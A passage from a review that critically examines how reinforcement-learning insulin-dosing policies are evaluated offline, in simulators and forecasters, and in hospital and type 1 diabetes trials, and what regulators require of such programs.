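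Its treatment of meals makes that conclusion less convincing. The state includes a carbohydrate total in which a meal's weight halves every five minutes. As printed, the formula counts time from the start of the interval to the meal, so food eaten just before a decision gets almost no weight and food eaten three hours earlier gets full weight. This may be a misprint, but with the count reversed, 60 grams of carbohydrate eaten half an hour before the decision would still count as less than 1 gram, although much of it would not yet have reached the blood.

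*Deep Spectral Q-learning with Application to Mobile Health* (2023) tries to keep more detail from the five-minute readings while still making decisions less often. It scores its policies with fitted Q-evaluation, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) as the statistical model. A policy given only average glucose did worse, probably because averaging discarded useful information.

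A policy can also score well while recommending strange doses. *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) sorts insulin into five levels, from none to high, and reports that its learned policy recommends the highest level in most situations and none in some of the others. No doctor would treat a patient this way. The most likely reason is that the records contain too little data on what happens after high doses without food. Shi and colleagues had only 1,119 to 1,288 hourly decisions per patient in the same dataset, and few of those can have involved large doses at unusual times. Reporting the distribution of recommended doses, as the 2023 paper does, is an easy check that every such study could include.

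*Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions* (2023) reports a "safe proportion" of 82.2% for its method, against 67.3% for a baseline designed for safety and 44.6% for soft actor-critic. The test used only recorded states that led to glucose outside 80 to 140 mg/dl, so these percentages measure how often each policy passed a safety test in those states, not how much of the day a patient would spend in range.

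### Basal doses scored entirely offline

Zhu (2022), in *Deep Learning in Diabetes Management*, built a system that trains and scores a basal policy without dosing a patient, and published the work with colleagues in 2023. His earlier program had learned basal dosing by trial and error in a simulator. The new system trains the policy with TD3-BC, which balances a high estimated value against imitation of the recorded doses, and then scores it with fitted Q-evaluation.

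The researchers first tried it on records from 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents in the UVA/Padova simulator. They also tested the finished policies in the simulator, so their results did not require off-policy estimates. Time in range rose significantly in both groups, and time below and above range fell. The baseline was a pump that suspends insulin when glucose is low, which is easier to beat than a modern hybrid closed loop.

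The simulator also let them compare each policy's estimated value with the value it actually achieved. The two had high rank correlations, so the offline scores put the policies in nearly the right order.

Scores can rank policies correctly and still be wrong. Suppose three policies have true values of −60, −61 and −90, and the estimates are −20, −30 and −40. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, although every estimate is far too optimistic and the two nearly equal policies look quite different. A clinic could use such scores to choose the best of several policies, but it would need accurate values to decide whether any of them was safe enough to try.

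A correlation across patients can also be high because some people's glucose is easier to control than others', so almost any policy will score better on them. An evaluation method could therefore rank patients correctly without showing which of two policies suits a given patient better, which is the choice a doctor would face.

After the simulator results supported the method, the researchers applied it to data from all 12 people in OhioT1DM. For each person, the estimated value of the learned policy was notably higher than the baseline. These values are estimated sums of rewards, so they don't measure time in range.

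An improvement in all 12 is encouraging, but the check in the simulator doesn't fully carry over to them. In a simulation, no snack or illness goes unrecorded, and researchers can vary the basal doses as much as they like. Fitted Q-evaluation may rank policies well under those conditions and much less well on records that omit some reasons for doses and have a nearly fixed basal programme. Some of the apparent gain may also arise because training selects doses with high estimated values and the evaluation then uses a similar kind of estimate.

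### A fitted model of each patient

Deng and colleagues scored their policies in models of the six people in OhioT1DM with heart-rate data. For each person, they fitted a version of the Roy-Parker exercise model to about a month of records, then trained a BCQ policy and a TD3-BC policy. In the fitted models, both policies raised the time glucose spent between 80 and 180 mg/dl for all six people, and TD3-BC did slightly better. The researchers used a narrower range than usual because they were concerned that sensors overestimate low glucose.

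To fit the model, they trained a neural network to match the recorded glucose and satisfy the Roy-Parker equations as closely as possible. They let 12 of the model's constants change over the month, each between 0.2 and 1.8 times a reference value. Most of the fitted glucose values fell in the two safest zones of the Clarke error grid, a chart that sorts errors by whether they would lead to wrong treatment.

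With so much freedom in the model, a good fit is weaker evidence that the model is right. If someone eats an unlogged snack at 15:00, the model can match the rise in glucose by making insulin less effective for a few hours. A learned policy is then rewarded for handling a drop in insulin sensitivity that never happened. The fitted constants also apply only to the month in the record, so the model can't predict the next day without assuming how they will change.

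The researchers reduced the data to one point an hour, which hides fast changes after meals and during exercise. They also smoothed the model's inputs over a moving window of 30 data points to speed up the fitting. That window covers two and a half hours if the readings are five minutes apart, or 30 hours if they are hourly. The longer window would average breakfast with the previous night's dinner. Either would blur a half-hour bike ride, which is a serious drawback because the study set out to account for exercise.

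Insulin acts too soon in the model Deng and colleagues used, because infused insulin enters the blood directly instead of being absorbed slowly from under the skin. They treated an ordinary bolus as lasting ten minutes, although the model does include a delay between insulin reaching the blood and taking effect. A policy can therefore respond late to high glucose and still bring it down quickly. In a person, the same response would leave more insulin still to act when glucose was already falling. They suggest adding delays and different insulin types in future versions.

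OhioT1DM doesn't give body weight, so the researchers set it at 60 kg for everyone. This probably matters less than the other choices. Weight multiplies the two exercise effects in the glucose equation, so for someone who weighs 90 kg, the fit can produce the same glucose curve by making the constants behind those effects 1.5 times too large. But the constants would then no longer describe that person's body, and comparing them between patients could be misleading.

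Each policy receives only the last five glucose values, with no information about meals, exercise or earlier insulin doses. Deng and colleagues present this as progress towards a system that needs no announcements, but it also leaves the policy without an estimate of insulin on board. They report that insulin rose roughly in line with glucose in most patients under the learned policies. The proportional term of a PID controller behaves similarly. The study did not compare the policies with a PID controller, so it is unclear whether the learning added anything.

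For a glucose g between 80 and 180 mg/dl, the reward is −((g − 120)/120)², which never falls below −0.25. Every reading outside that range scores −10, so a glucose of 79 counts the same as a glucose of 30. Time in range is a poor reward for the same reason. The main protection against overdoses is an infusion rate limit of 90 milliunits a minute, or 5.4 units an hour. An hour at that rate would lower the average virtual adult's glucose by about 216 mg/dl. The learned policies seldom reached their maximum dose, but the only evidence of how safe their usual doses were comes from the fitted models.

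The researchers trained for 10,000 episodes and kept the policy from the episode with the highest reward for each patient and algorithm. They also searched for the best training settings and found that larger networks helped with two patients. They then tested these policies on the same month of meals and exercise, in a model fitted to the same record, so some of the improvement may be specific to that month.

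OhioT1DM includes a separate eighth week for testing, which the study left out because the researchers weren't sure how to merge it with the first seven. They could have used it without merging it, by choosing each policy on the earlier weeks and then running it in a separate model fitted to the eighth. This would have shown whether the gains persisted in a new week of meals, though not how a person would respond.

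Only one of the six people, patient 591, had a notable period of low glucose. The other five mainly had high glucose, so a policy could improve their time in range largely by giving more insulin. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is stronger for treating highs than for preventing lows, although preventing lows during exercise was one of their main aims.

They also interpret the model's hidden values, saying for example that patient 591 may have a higher risk of too much insulin in the blood than patient 588 because the fitted insulin curve is often higher. The curve is weak evidence about either patient's physiology, because nobody measured their blood insulin and the curve depends on the recorded doses, the assumed weight and constants that the researchers allowed to drift.

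### A glucose forecast in place of a patient

A forecasting program is easier to build than a physiological model because it only has to learn patterns in the data. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, published in *JMIR Diabetes* in June 2026, used the records of all 12 people in OhioT1DM to build a simulation. It trained a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table) to choose among small insulin doses such as 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units. The main result is a time in range of 64.06%.

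The comparison figure, a time in range of 62.10%, comes from an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* uses the LSTM only to forecast glucose, not to choose doses, so the figure can only describe glucose values that the LSTM predicted or that the patients recorded. The gap of two percentage points therefore can't show that one treatment works better than another.

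The study also scores both programs by prediction error. The dosing program's typical error was about 10 to 12 mg/dl, depending on the measure. A small error is good in a forecast but means little for a dosing policy, because better doses than the patient took should make glucose differ from the record and so increase the error.

The paper also highlights a mean glucose of 80.06 mg/dl. In the body text, this is the glucose level in one simulated state, at noon, an hour after both a meal and a dose. A true average of 80 mg/dl would be alarming in someone who takes insulin, because normal variation around it would include many low readings.

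Training lasted 10 episodes of about 1,000 to 2,000 five-minute steps, or about 35 to 70 simulated days, while Fox and colleagues used 6,000 days per patient. The researchers attribute the short training to limited computing power and plan to run at least 300 episodes. They also calculated confidence intervals from just the two programs. The interval for the average absolute error runs from −32 to 46 mg/dl, although an absolute error can't be negative.

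Many glucose entries were close to zero, which the researchers say could mean low glucose or faulty readings, but nobody could survive with glucose near zero. The data have about 1.2 million rows, while 12 people over eight weeks would produce at most about 194,000 five-minute readings. Many rows therefore probably belong to other sensors or events and have a zero where there was no glucose reading. The researchers describe clipping and flagging values below 40 mg/dl, but a clipped zero would still look like a severe low unless the program also excluded it.

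The study used a method called LIME to estimate how much each input contributed to individual predictions. In the example the paper prints, the bolus dose raised predicted glucose by 2.9 units, even though insulin lowers glucose. The researchers suggest that a mismatch in timing caused this. A simpler explanation is that people usually take boluses with food, a pattern that probably also distorted Luckett and colleagues' patient model. A program that treats a bolus as a sign of food could still forecast glucose well, but using it to choose doses would be dangerous.

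#### GUIDE

*GUIDE* recommends actions to people who already use an automated pump. Every hour, it can suggest a bolus of 2 to 15 units, a snack of 5 to 50 grams of carbohydrate, or nothing, and it picks the minute for any bolus or snack. It assumes that people follow every suggestion.

For each of the 25 people in AZT1D, the researchers used the first 80% of the record to train a program that predicts the next hour of glucose from the past six. To simulate a day, they ran the program 24 times in a row, feeding each hour's predictions into the next run along with random meals and the policy's actions. They tested each policy from ten starting points per person, spaced an hour apart in later records.

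The offline algorithms in *GUIDE* learned from a fixed set of steps generated by this simulator. They did not learn directly from patients' recorded decisions, which shaped the predictor. The best policy used CQL-BC, which adds TD3-BC's imitation penalty to conservative Q-learning.

| Source of the figures | Time in range | Time below range | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL-BC, predicted | 85.5% | 0.5% | 15.2% |
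| TD3-BC, predicted | 83.8% | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| Proximal policy optimisation (online), predicted | 78.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Random actions, predicted | 61.8% | 5.9% | 20.7% |
| Patients' own glucose, recorded | 77.4% | 1.4% | 29.1% |

The 85.5% figure comes from a predictor's output, while the 77.4% comes from recorded glucose. The researchers warn that the two aren't directly equivalent, but they also report a statistically significant difference between them.

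The warning matters because predicted glucose varies only about half as much as real glucose under every learned policy, as the last column shows. Forecasts tend to be smoother than the data, and smoothness alone raises time in range. If a person's readings followed a bell curve around an average of 140 mg/dl, about 79% would be in range with the patients' coefficient of variation of 29.1%, and about 97% with a coefficient of 15.2%. That difference is more than twice the gap between CQL-BC and the patients' own results.

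If the random policy picks evenly among the three kinds of action and evenly within the permitted range of doses, it gives about eight boluses a day averaging 8.5 units, or 68 units in total, at arbitrary times. The average virtual adult uses 42.5 units a day, including basal insulin, and a single 15-unit bolus without food could kill. Yet under random dosing the predictor put glucose below range only 5.9% of the time, and it predicted steadier glucose than the patients actually had. The predictor evidently responds far too weakly to insulin, at least when the dose is unusual. This is to be expected from records in which nearly every large bolus comes with a meal.

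The comparison between algorithms is fairer because the same predictor was used to score them all. CQL-BC and TD3-BC did significantly better than proximal policy optimisation but did not differ significantly from each other. Even that ranking might change in real patients, because this predictor would lower a policy's score only slightly for overdosing.

Researchers could easily test the predictor by running it for whole days on the meals and boluses each patient recorded, then checking whether it reproduces a time in range near 77% and a coefficient of variation near 29%. If it didn't, they would know how much of a policy's apparent gain came from the predictor.

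*GUIDE* also checks whether its suggestions resemble what patients usually do. It summarises each person's habits in six numbers, such as meals per day and average bolus size, and finds an average cosine similarity of 0.87 between patient and policy, where 1 means identical proportions. This measure can miss dangerous differences. If two people both eat 60-gram meals but one takes an average bolus of 4 units and the other takes 12, the cosine similarity of their meal and bolus sizes is 0.99, unless the researchers rescale the numbers first. On another of the paper's measures, policy and patient differ by an average of 84% per feature, which suggests that many of the recommended amounts or timings were far from the patients' habits.

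### One policy across countries and types of diabetes

Mi and colleagues applied implicit Q-learning to sensor data from OhioT1DM and two Shanghai groups, one with type 1 diabetes and one with type 2. The algorithm is attractive for insulin dosing because it learns without evaluating doses that are missing from the record. To update a Q-value, it estimates the value of the better of the recorded doses in the next state, using an average that gives extra weight to high values.

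In the earlier record, doses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units had values of −60, −55 and −50, which average −55. If values above the average count nine times as much as values below it, the weighted average becomes about −51.4, close to the best dose's value of −50. A false value for 5 units can't enter the calculation because that dose isn't in the record.

The reported times in range are 68.5% for OhioT1DM, 54.3% for the Shanghai patients with type 1 diabetes and 78.9% for those with type 2. No patient took the policy's doses, so these figures can't measure its effect. They could come from recorded glucose, a predictor's output or a simulation, and each would need a different interpretation.

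When Mi and colleagues moved policies from one dataset to another, the policies kept more than 98% of their performance. They conclude that the algorithm has learned basic facts about glucose and insulin that hold across regions and types of diabetes. That would be surprising, because people with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin and often respond weakly to it, so a dose that suits one of them could be far too large for someone with type 1.

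Another possible explanation is that the score hardly depends on the policy. If time in range came mostly from the patients' recorded glucose, almost any policy would appear to transfer perfectly, because recorded glucose doesn't change when a policy chooses different doses. Scoring a deliberately bad policy, such as one that always gives the largest dose, would help test this. If that policy also kept 98% of the performance, the test would be measuring the patients' own glucose control.

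## Tests with doctors and patients

Estimates from old records can't show what a dose does to a person, so some researchers have asked doctors to judge a program's doses, and a few have given the doses to patients. Most of this work took place in hospitals, where staff can reject a bad dose and treat low glucose quickly.

### RL-DITR, from records to the ward

The reinforcement-learning system that has gone furthest in tests with doctors and patients is RL-DITR, which doses insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. According to *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, its developers used records of 119,941 days of treatment from 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai. They divided each day into seven periods: before and after each meal, and bedtime.

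The researchers first trained a patient model that condenses a patient's history, including glucose, insulin, laboratory results and symptoms extracted from doctors' notes, into a set of numbers. The model uses these numbers and a dose of 1 to 40 units to predict the patient's next state, glucose and reward. Its next-day glucose predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dl for patients outside the training data. One unit of insulin lowers glucose by roughly that much in the average virtual adult with type 1 diabetes, so the model is a crude guide to small dose changes.

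The dosing policy was then trained with this model, using the rewards in the records, the rewards the model predicted for new doses, and a penalty for departing from the doctors' doses. The penalty serves the same purpose as the imitation term in TD3-BC. To plan a day, the program builds sequences of seven doses, keeping the ten most promising at each step.

The reward runs from −1 to 1 and is highest at about 112 mg/dl. The researchers call it a Magni function, but its constants are Kovatchev's. Any glucose below 70 mg/dl scores −1, and so does any glucose above about 219, so the program gets the same penalty for a reading of 65 as for one of 30. (The printed formula also misplaces a bracket, as Fox's thesis did. Read literally, it gives −1 at every glucose level.)

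The researchers next compared the program with 15 doctors on 226 insulin doses for 40 past patients. Three senior endocrinologists, who didn't know which doses came from the program, set the reference doses. The program's average error was 1.18 units, against 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. In a separate set of 40 cases from another hospital, the panel preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's about 64% of the time, and about 66% when it repeated the review at least two weeks later. Both comparisons relied on expert judgment and didn't measure how patients fared on the program's doses.

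In 2022 the researchers tested RL-DITR on 16 inpatients for up to five days each. A doctor reviewed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. The table compares the first and last 24 hours of treatment.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean finger-prick glucose | 200 mg/dl (11.1 mmol/l) | 155 mg/dl (8.6 mmol/l) |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below range | 1.2% | 1.3% |
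| Time above range | 37.5% | 13.6% |

No patient had severe low glucose, defined in the trial as a finger-prick reading below 40 mg/dl or an episode that required another person's help.

### What a trial without a control group can show

Glucose clearly fell, but the trial had no control group, so the program's share of the fall is unknown. Glucose would probably have fallen under any competent treatment. The patients had been admitted to hospital because their glucose was high, they then ate standard meals at regular times, and their doctors had already chosen a starting insulin regimen.

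The researchers' sample size calculation supports this. They assumed that average glucose would start at about 11 mmol/l and fall by 2.5 mmol/l when clinicians adjusted the insulin. Under RL-DITR, it fell by the same amount, from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/l.

A simpler program from the same hospital group did at least as well in a similar trial. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a system called iNCDSS on 23 inpatients for a week. The system predicts doses from patients' records using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and involves no reinforcement learning. Daily glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/l (204 to 142 mg/dl). The trials differed in length and patients, so this doesn't prove that iNCDSS is better, but reinforcement learning evidently isn't necessary for a fall in glucose like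 the one seen with RL-DITR.

The safety result is also hard to interpret. Doctors adopted 90.2% of RL-DITR's recommendations and rejected the rest, so the good record reflects both the program and the doctors' judgment. Nobody knows what the rejected doses would have done. Sixteen patients is too few to rule out a serious risk. Even if each patient had a 17% chance of severe low blood sugar during the trial, a group of 16 would have no cases about one time in twenty.

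iNCDSS has since had the randomised trial that RL-DITR lacks. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals either to the program or to endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience. Over five days, time in range was 76.4% with the program and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. The program therefore met the trial's standard for being no worse than the doctors, which allowed it to fall up to 6 points behind, but the trial didn't show that it was better. Patients in both groups spent about 3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dl, and nobody had a severe low.

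Ward doctors again reviewed the recommendations, and this time they adopted 752 of 760, so the result reflects the program's own doses more closely. Time in range varied so much between patients that a superiority trial would need about 480 people in each group to detect a true gain of three points with 80% power.

### GLUCOSE, judged by doctors only

In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) used offline learning to develop GLUCOSE, a program that recommends an hourly insulin dose during the first day after heart surgery. The stress of the operation often raises glucose during this period, even in people without diabetes. Only about 14% of the patients in the development data had type 2 diabetes, and 0.5% had type 1.

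GLUCOSE combines conservative Q-learning with a "distributional" Q-function, which estimates the whole range of possible future rewards instead of only their average. Suppose one dose always leads to a total reward of −10, while another leads to −5 in 19 cases out of 20 and to −105 in the other, perhaps because glucose crashes. Both average −10, so an ordinary Q-function gives them the same value. A distributional Q-function also captures the chance of −105, but a program avoids the riskier dose only if it uses that information when choosing.

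The researchers trained GLUCOSE on 5,228 patients from the MIMIC-IV hospital database and tested it on 920 others from the same database and 649 from a second database. GLUCOSE had higher estimated rewards than the clinicians in both tests, but those estimates came from fitted Q-evaluation. The data were grouped into one-hour intervals, and Frost and colleagues found that this can make cause and effect appear reversed in MIMIC-IV.

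The best-known result is an average dose error of 0.9 units for the program and 1.97 units for the clinicians who had treated the patients. The error is the distance from the mean of the doses that two senior endocrinologists recommended. The endocrinologists gave recommendations for only ten patients from each database. They saw each patient's complete record, including the doses given and the glucose that followed, while the treating clinicians had to decide without knowing what would happen next.

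Like the clinicians, GLUCOSE had no access to later glucose readings, so its smaller error counts in its favour. But part of the advantage may come from cautious dosing. In the tenth of cases where the program and the clinicians disagreed most, glucose averaged 142 mg/dl, and the clinicians gave 5.9 units while the program recommended 1.8. An endocrinologist who could see glucose drop afterwards would also tend to choose a smaller dose.

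The internal result is probably too favourable as well, because the researchers trained 200 versions of the program, kept the one with the best estimated performance on the internal test patients, and then used ten of those same patients for the dose comparison. In the second database the errors were much closer to each other, at 1.90 units for GLUCOSE and 2.24 for the clinicians. The researchers had to leave 4,838 patients out of that database's main test, mostly because their insulin records were unclear.

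Six other clinicians, also with the full record, then recommended doses for the same 20 patients. On the internal patients, senior intensive-care doctors had an average error of 0.82 units, junior doctors 1.15 and nurse practitioners 1.23. None of these differed significantly from GLUCOSE's 0.9. Two further senior doctors, who didn't know the source of each plan, rated GLUCOSE's plans at least as safe, effective and acceptable as those from senior intensive-care doctors.

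Desman and colleagues did not use GLUCOSE to dose patients. They report that time in range was highest when clinicians gave the dose the program would have given, and the RL-DITR study found a similar pattern. This is weak evidence that following the program helps. Stable patients are easier to dose, so the program's dose is more likely to match the doctor's, and these patients are also more likely to stay in range whatever dose they receive. Desman and colleagues recommend running GLUCOSE silently alongside normal care, then testing it in a clinical trial.

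### Trials in type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes have tried several kinds of AI dosing, but rarely reinforcement learning. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, five of them in type 1 diabetes. All five were crossover trials, in which each person uses both treatments in turn, and none tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the four that directly compared time in range.

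| System tested | Compared with | Length | Time in range | Time below range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | The predictive controller it imitates | 20 hours each | 86.1% vs 87.3% | 1.9% vs 1.8% |
| Exercise-aware predictive controller | A simpler exercise-aware controller | 76 hours in total | 71.2% vs 75.5% | 1.0% vs 1.3% |
| PEPPER bolus adviser | Standard bolus calculator | 12 weeks each | 62.5% vs 58.4% | No significant difference |
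| ABC4D bolus adviser | Non-adaptive bolus calculator | 12 weeks each | Changed by +0.1 vs +1.9 points | – |

The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas was trained to imitate an existing model predictive controller, using about 4.5 million simulated days of that controller's operation. Its doses differed from the controller's by an average of only 0.03 units an hour, and it computed them in about a sixth of the time. The goal was to fit a good controller onto a small device, so equal glucose control counts as success. In a related trial, six adults spent a week on AIDANET, a University of Virginia controller that also runs on a small neural network. They did not announce meals, and their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time.

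PEPPER and ABC4D compare each new meal with similar past ones to adjust the bolus. Neither significantly improved time in range. Only 33 people completed enough of the ABC4D trial for analysis, and they accepted 78.7% of the meal doses ABC4D suggested, compared with 93.5% of those from the ordinary calculator.

The exercise-aware controller is the most relevant to what simulators leave out. It estimates exertion from a smartwatch's heart-rate and movement readings and adjusts insulin automatically, whereas the comparison system asked users to confirm that they were exercising. In the two hours after exercise, average glucose was 131 mg/dl with the automatic system and 144 mg/dl with the comparison system, and time below range was similar. Over a 12-hour session at the clinic, time below range was 1.3% with the automatic system and 2.5% with the comparison system, but a difference that size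 could easily be chance in such a small trial (p = 0.46).

Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning on insulin doses for high-fat meals and aerobic exercise, according to the June 2026 review *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*. A method that learns from individuals suits this problem because people differ in how strongly they respond to fat and exercise. The review presents the work as proof of concept and reinforcement learning as a research tool, not an established part of automated insulin delivery.

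A more direct test, of a learned feature called BPS_RL, began at the University of Virginia in 2025 after the FDA gave permission, as UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) reports. BPS_RL adds "priming" boluses to AIDANET, which still controls the rest of the insulin. Participants use AIDANET at home for a week and then stay at a hotel for three days, according to Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine Learning Bolus Priming*.

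The trial compares AIDANET with and without the learned feature, so any difference should come from what the program learned. This is a better design than most studies in this field have used. But the trial planned to enrol only 16 adults, according to Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, so it can detect only large effects and will provide little evidence about rare episodes of low blood sugar. It was due to finish in July 2025, and it isn't among the seven trials that Rodrigues and colleagues found a year later.

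The Virginia group has continued this work. Power's *AI Bolus Priming for Type 1 Diabetes* lists a trial in adults of a version that learns meal patterns and runs on a phone connected to a commercial pump and sensor. Anas El Fathi, who led the simulated study of long-acting insulin, is sponsoring another trial in people aged 14 to 21. It began in March 2026 and combines automated delivery with a self-learning bolus calculator and simplified meal announcements, according to WhichTrial's *Safety and Feasibility of a Self-Learning Bolus Calculator*. All three trials concern meal doses, and none tests a basal policy learned offline.

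### The results a new method has to beat

Approved automated systems have much stronger evidence than learned policies. In the iDCL trial in type 1 diabetes, time in range rose by ten percentage points and the gain lasted six months, far longer than any test of a learned policy in people.

The evidence now extends to type 2 diabetes. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes the largest such trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 319 adults to a Tandem pump with the Control-IQ+ algorithm or to their usual insulin treatment with a continuous glucose monitor. Over 13 weeks, HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.3% in the automated group and from 8.1% to 7.8% in the usual-treatment group. Time in range with the automated system rose from 48% to 64%, or nearly four more hours a day. Bellini (2026) wrote in *Diabetes Dialogue* that, as of October, three automated systems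 had been cleared for type 2 diabetes and a fourth might soon follow.

A new policy therefore needs a trial against one of these systems, since outperforming injections or a fixed-rate pump would show only that automation helps. Its time in range also can't be compared with figures from other trials. Both controllers in the 20-hour hotel test kept glucose in range more than 86% of the time, well above iDCL's 71%, but glucose is much easier to control during a short supervised stay than over six months of ordinary life.

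### What regulators ask of a program that learns

In the United States, researchers need the FDA's permission before they test a high-risk dosing device on people, and the FDA requires clinical evidence before it approves one for sale. For dosing algorithms that connect to separate pumps and sensors, the FDA asks for data that represent the intended users and for proof that the parts communicate securely and reliably.

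These rules are easiest to apply to a program that stops learning before approval, because the regulator can then assess the same version that patients will use, however the developers trained it. A policy learned offline meets this condition if its maker freezes it after training. The neural network in the Virginia trial was also fixed, but its developers still call for careful training and a separate safety system because it is hard to explain why a network chose a particular dose.

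A program that keeps learning becomes a different product each time it updates. For these programs, the FDA accepts a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker describes in advance what will change, how it will test each change and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024.

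Emerson and colleagues proposed retraining a policy regularly on each user's data. That would fit this framework only if the maker could specify a convincing test for every new version. Simulated patients could provide part of that test, but they would not cover illness or exercise. Regulators already accept some adaptation. The iLet, for example, adjusts its doses to each user, but it uses rules that its maker fixed beforehand.

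### From the ward to basal dosing at home

RL-DITR's results are most relevant to people who inject long-acting insulin, because the program learned to adjust those doses daily. But its trial patients had type 2 diabetes, so most probably still made some insulin. They ate standard meals, and the trial scheduled no exercise. The researchers acknowledge that a version for use outside hospital would need to account for diet and physical activity. GLUCOSE is even further from home use, because it covers the first day after heart surgery, when patients eat little or nothing.

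For basal injections at home, a learned policy would also have to outperform simple rules applied consistently. One of the type 2 trials in Rodrigues and colleagues' review tested a voice assistant that asked people for their fasting glucose and adjusted their basal dose by fixed, doctor-approved rules. Over eight weeks, the assistant changed the dose an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 times under usual care. Fasting glucose fell by 46 mg/dl with the assistant and rose by 23 mg/dl under usual care, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. The trial was small and relied on self-reported readings, but it suggests that much of the available benefit comes from adjusting the dose often enough.

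A doctor can review two sets of injections a day, but a pump that adjusts basal insulin every five minutes does so 288 times a day, mostly while its user is busy or asleep. An automatic check would have to replace the human one that protected the hospital patients. The exercise-aware controller had such a check, a separate program that suspended insulin when it predicted low blood glucose. PEPPER also had safety limits, which restricted about 5% of its recommended boluses.
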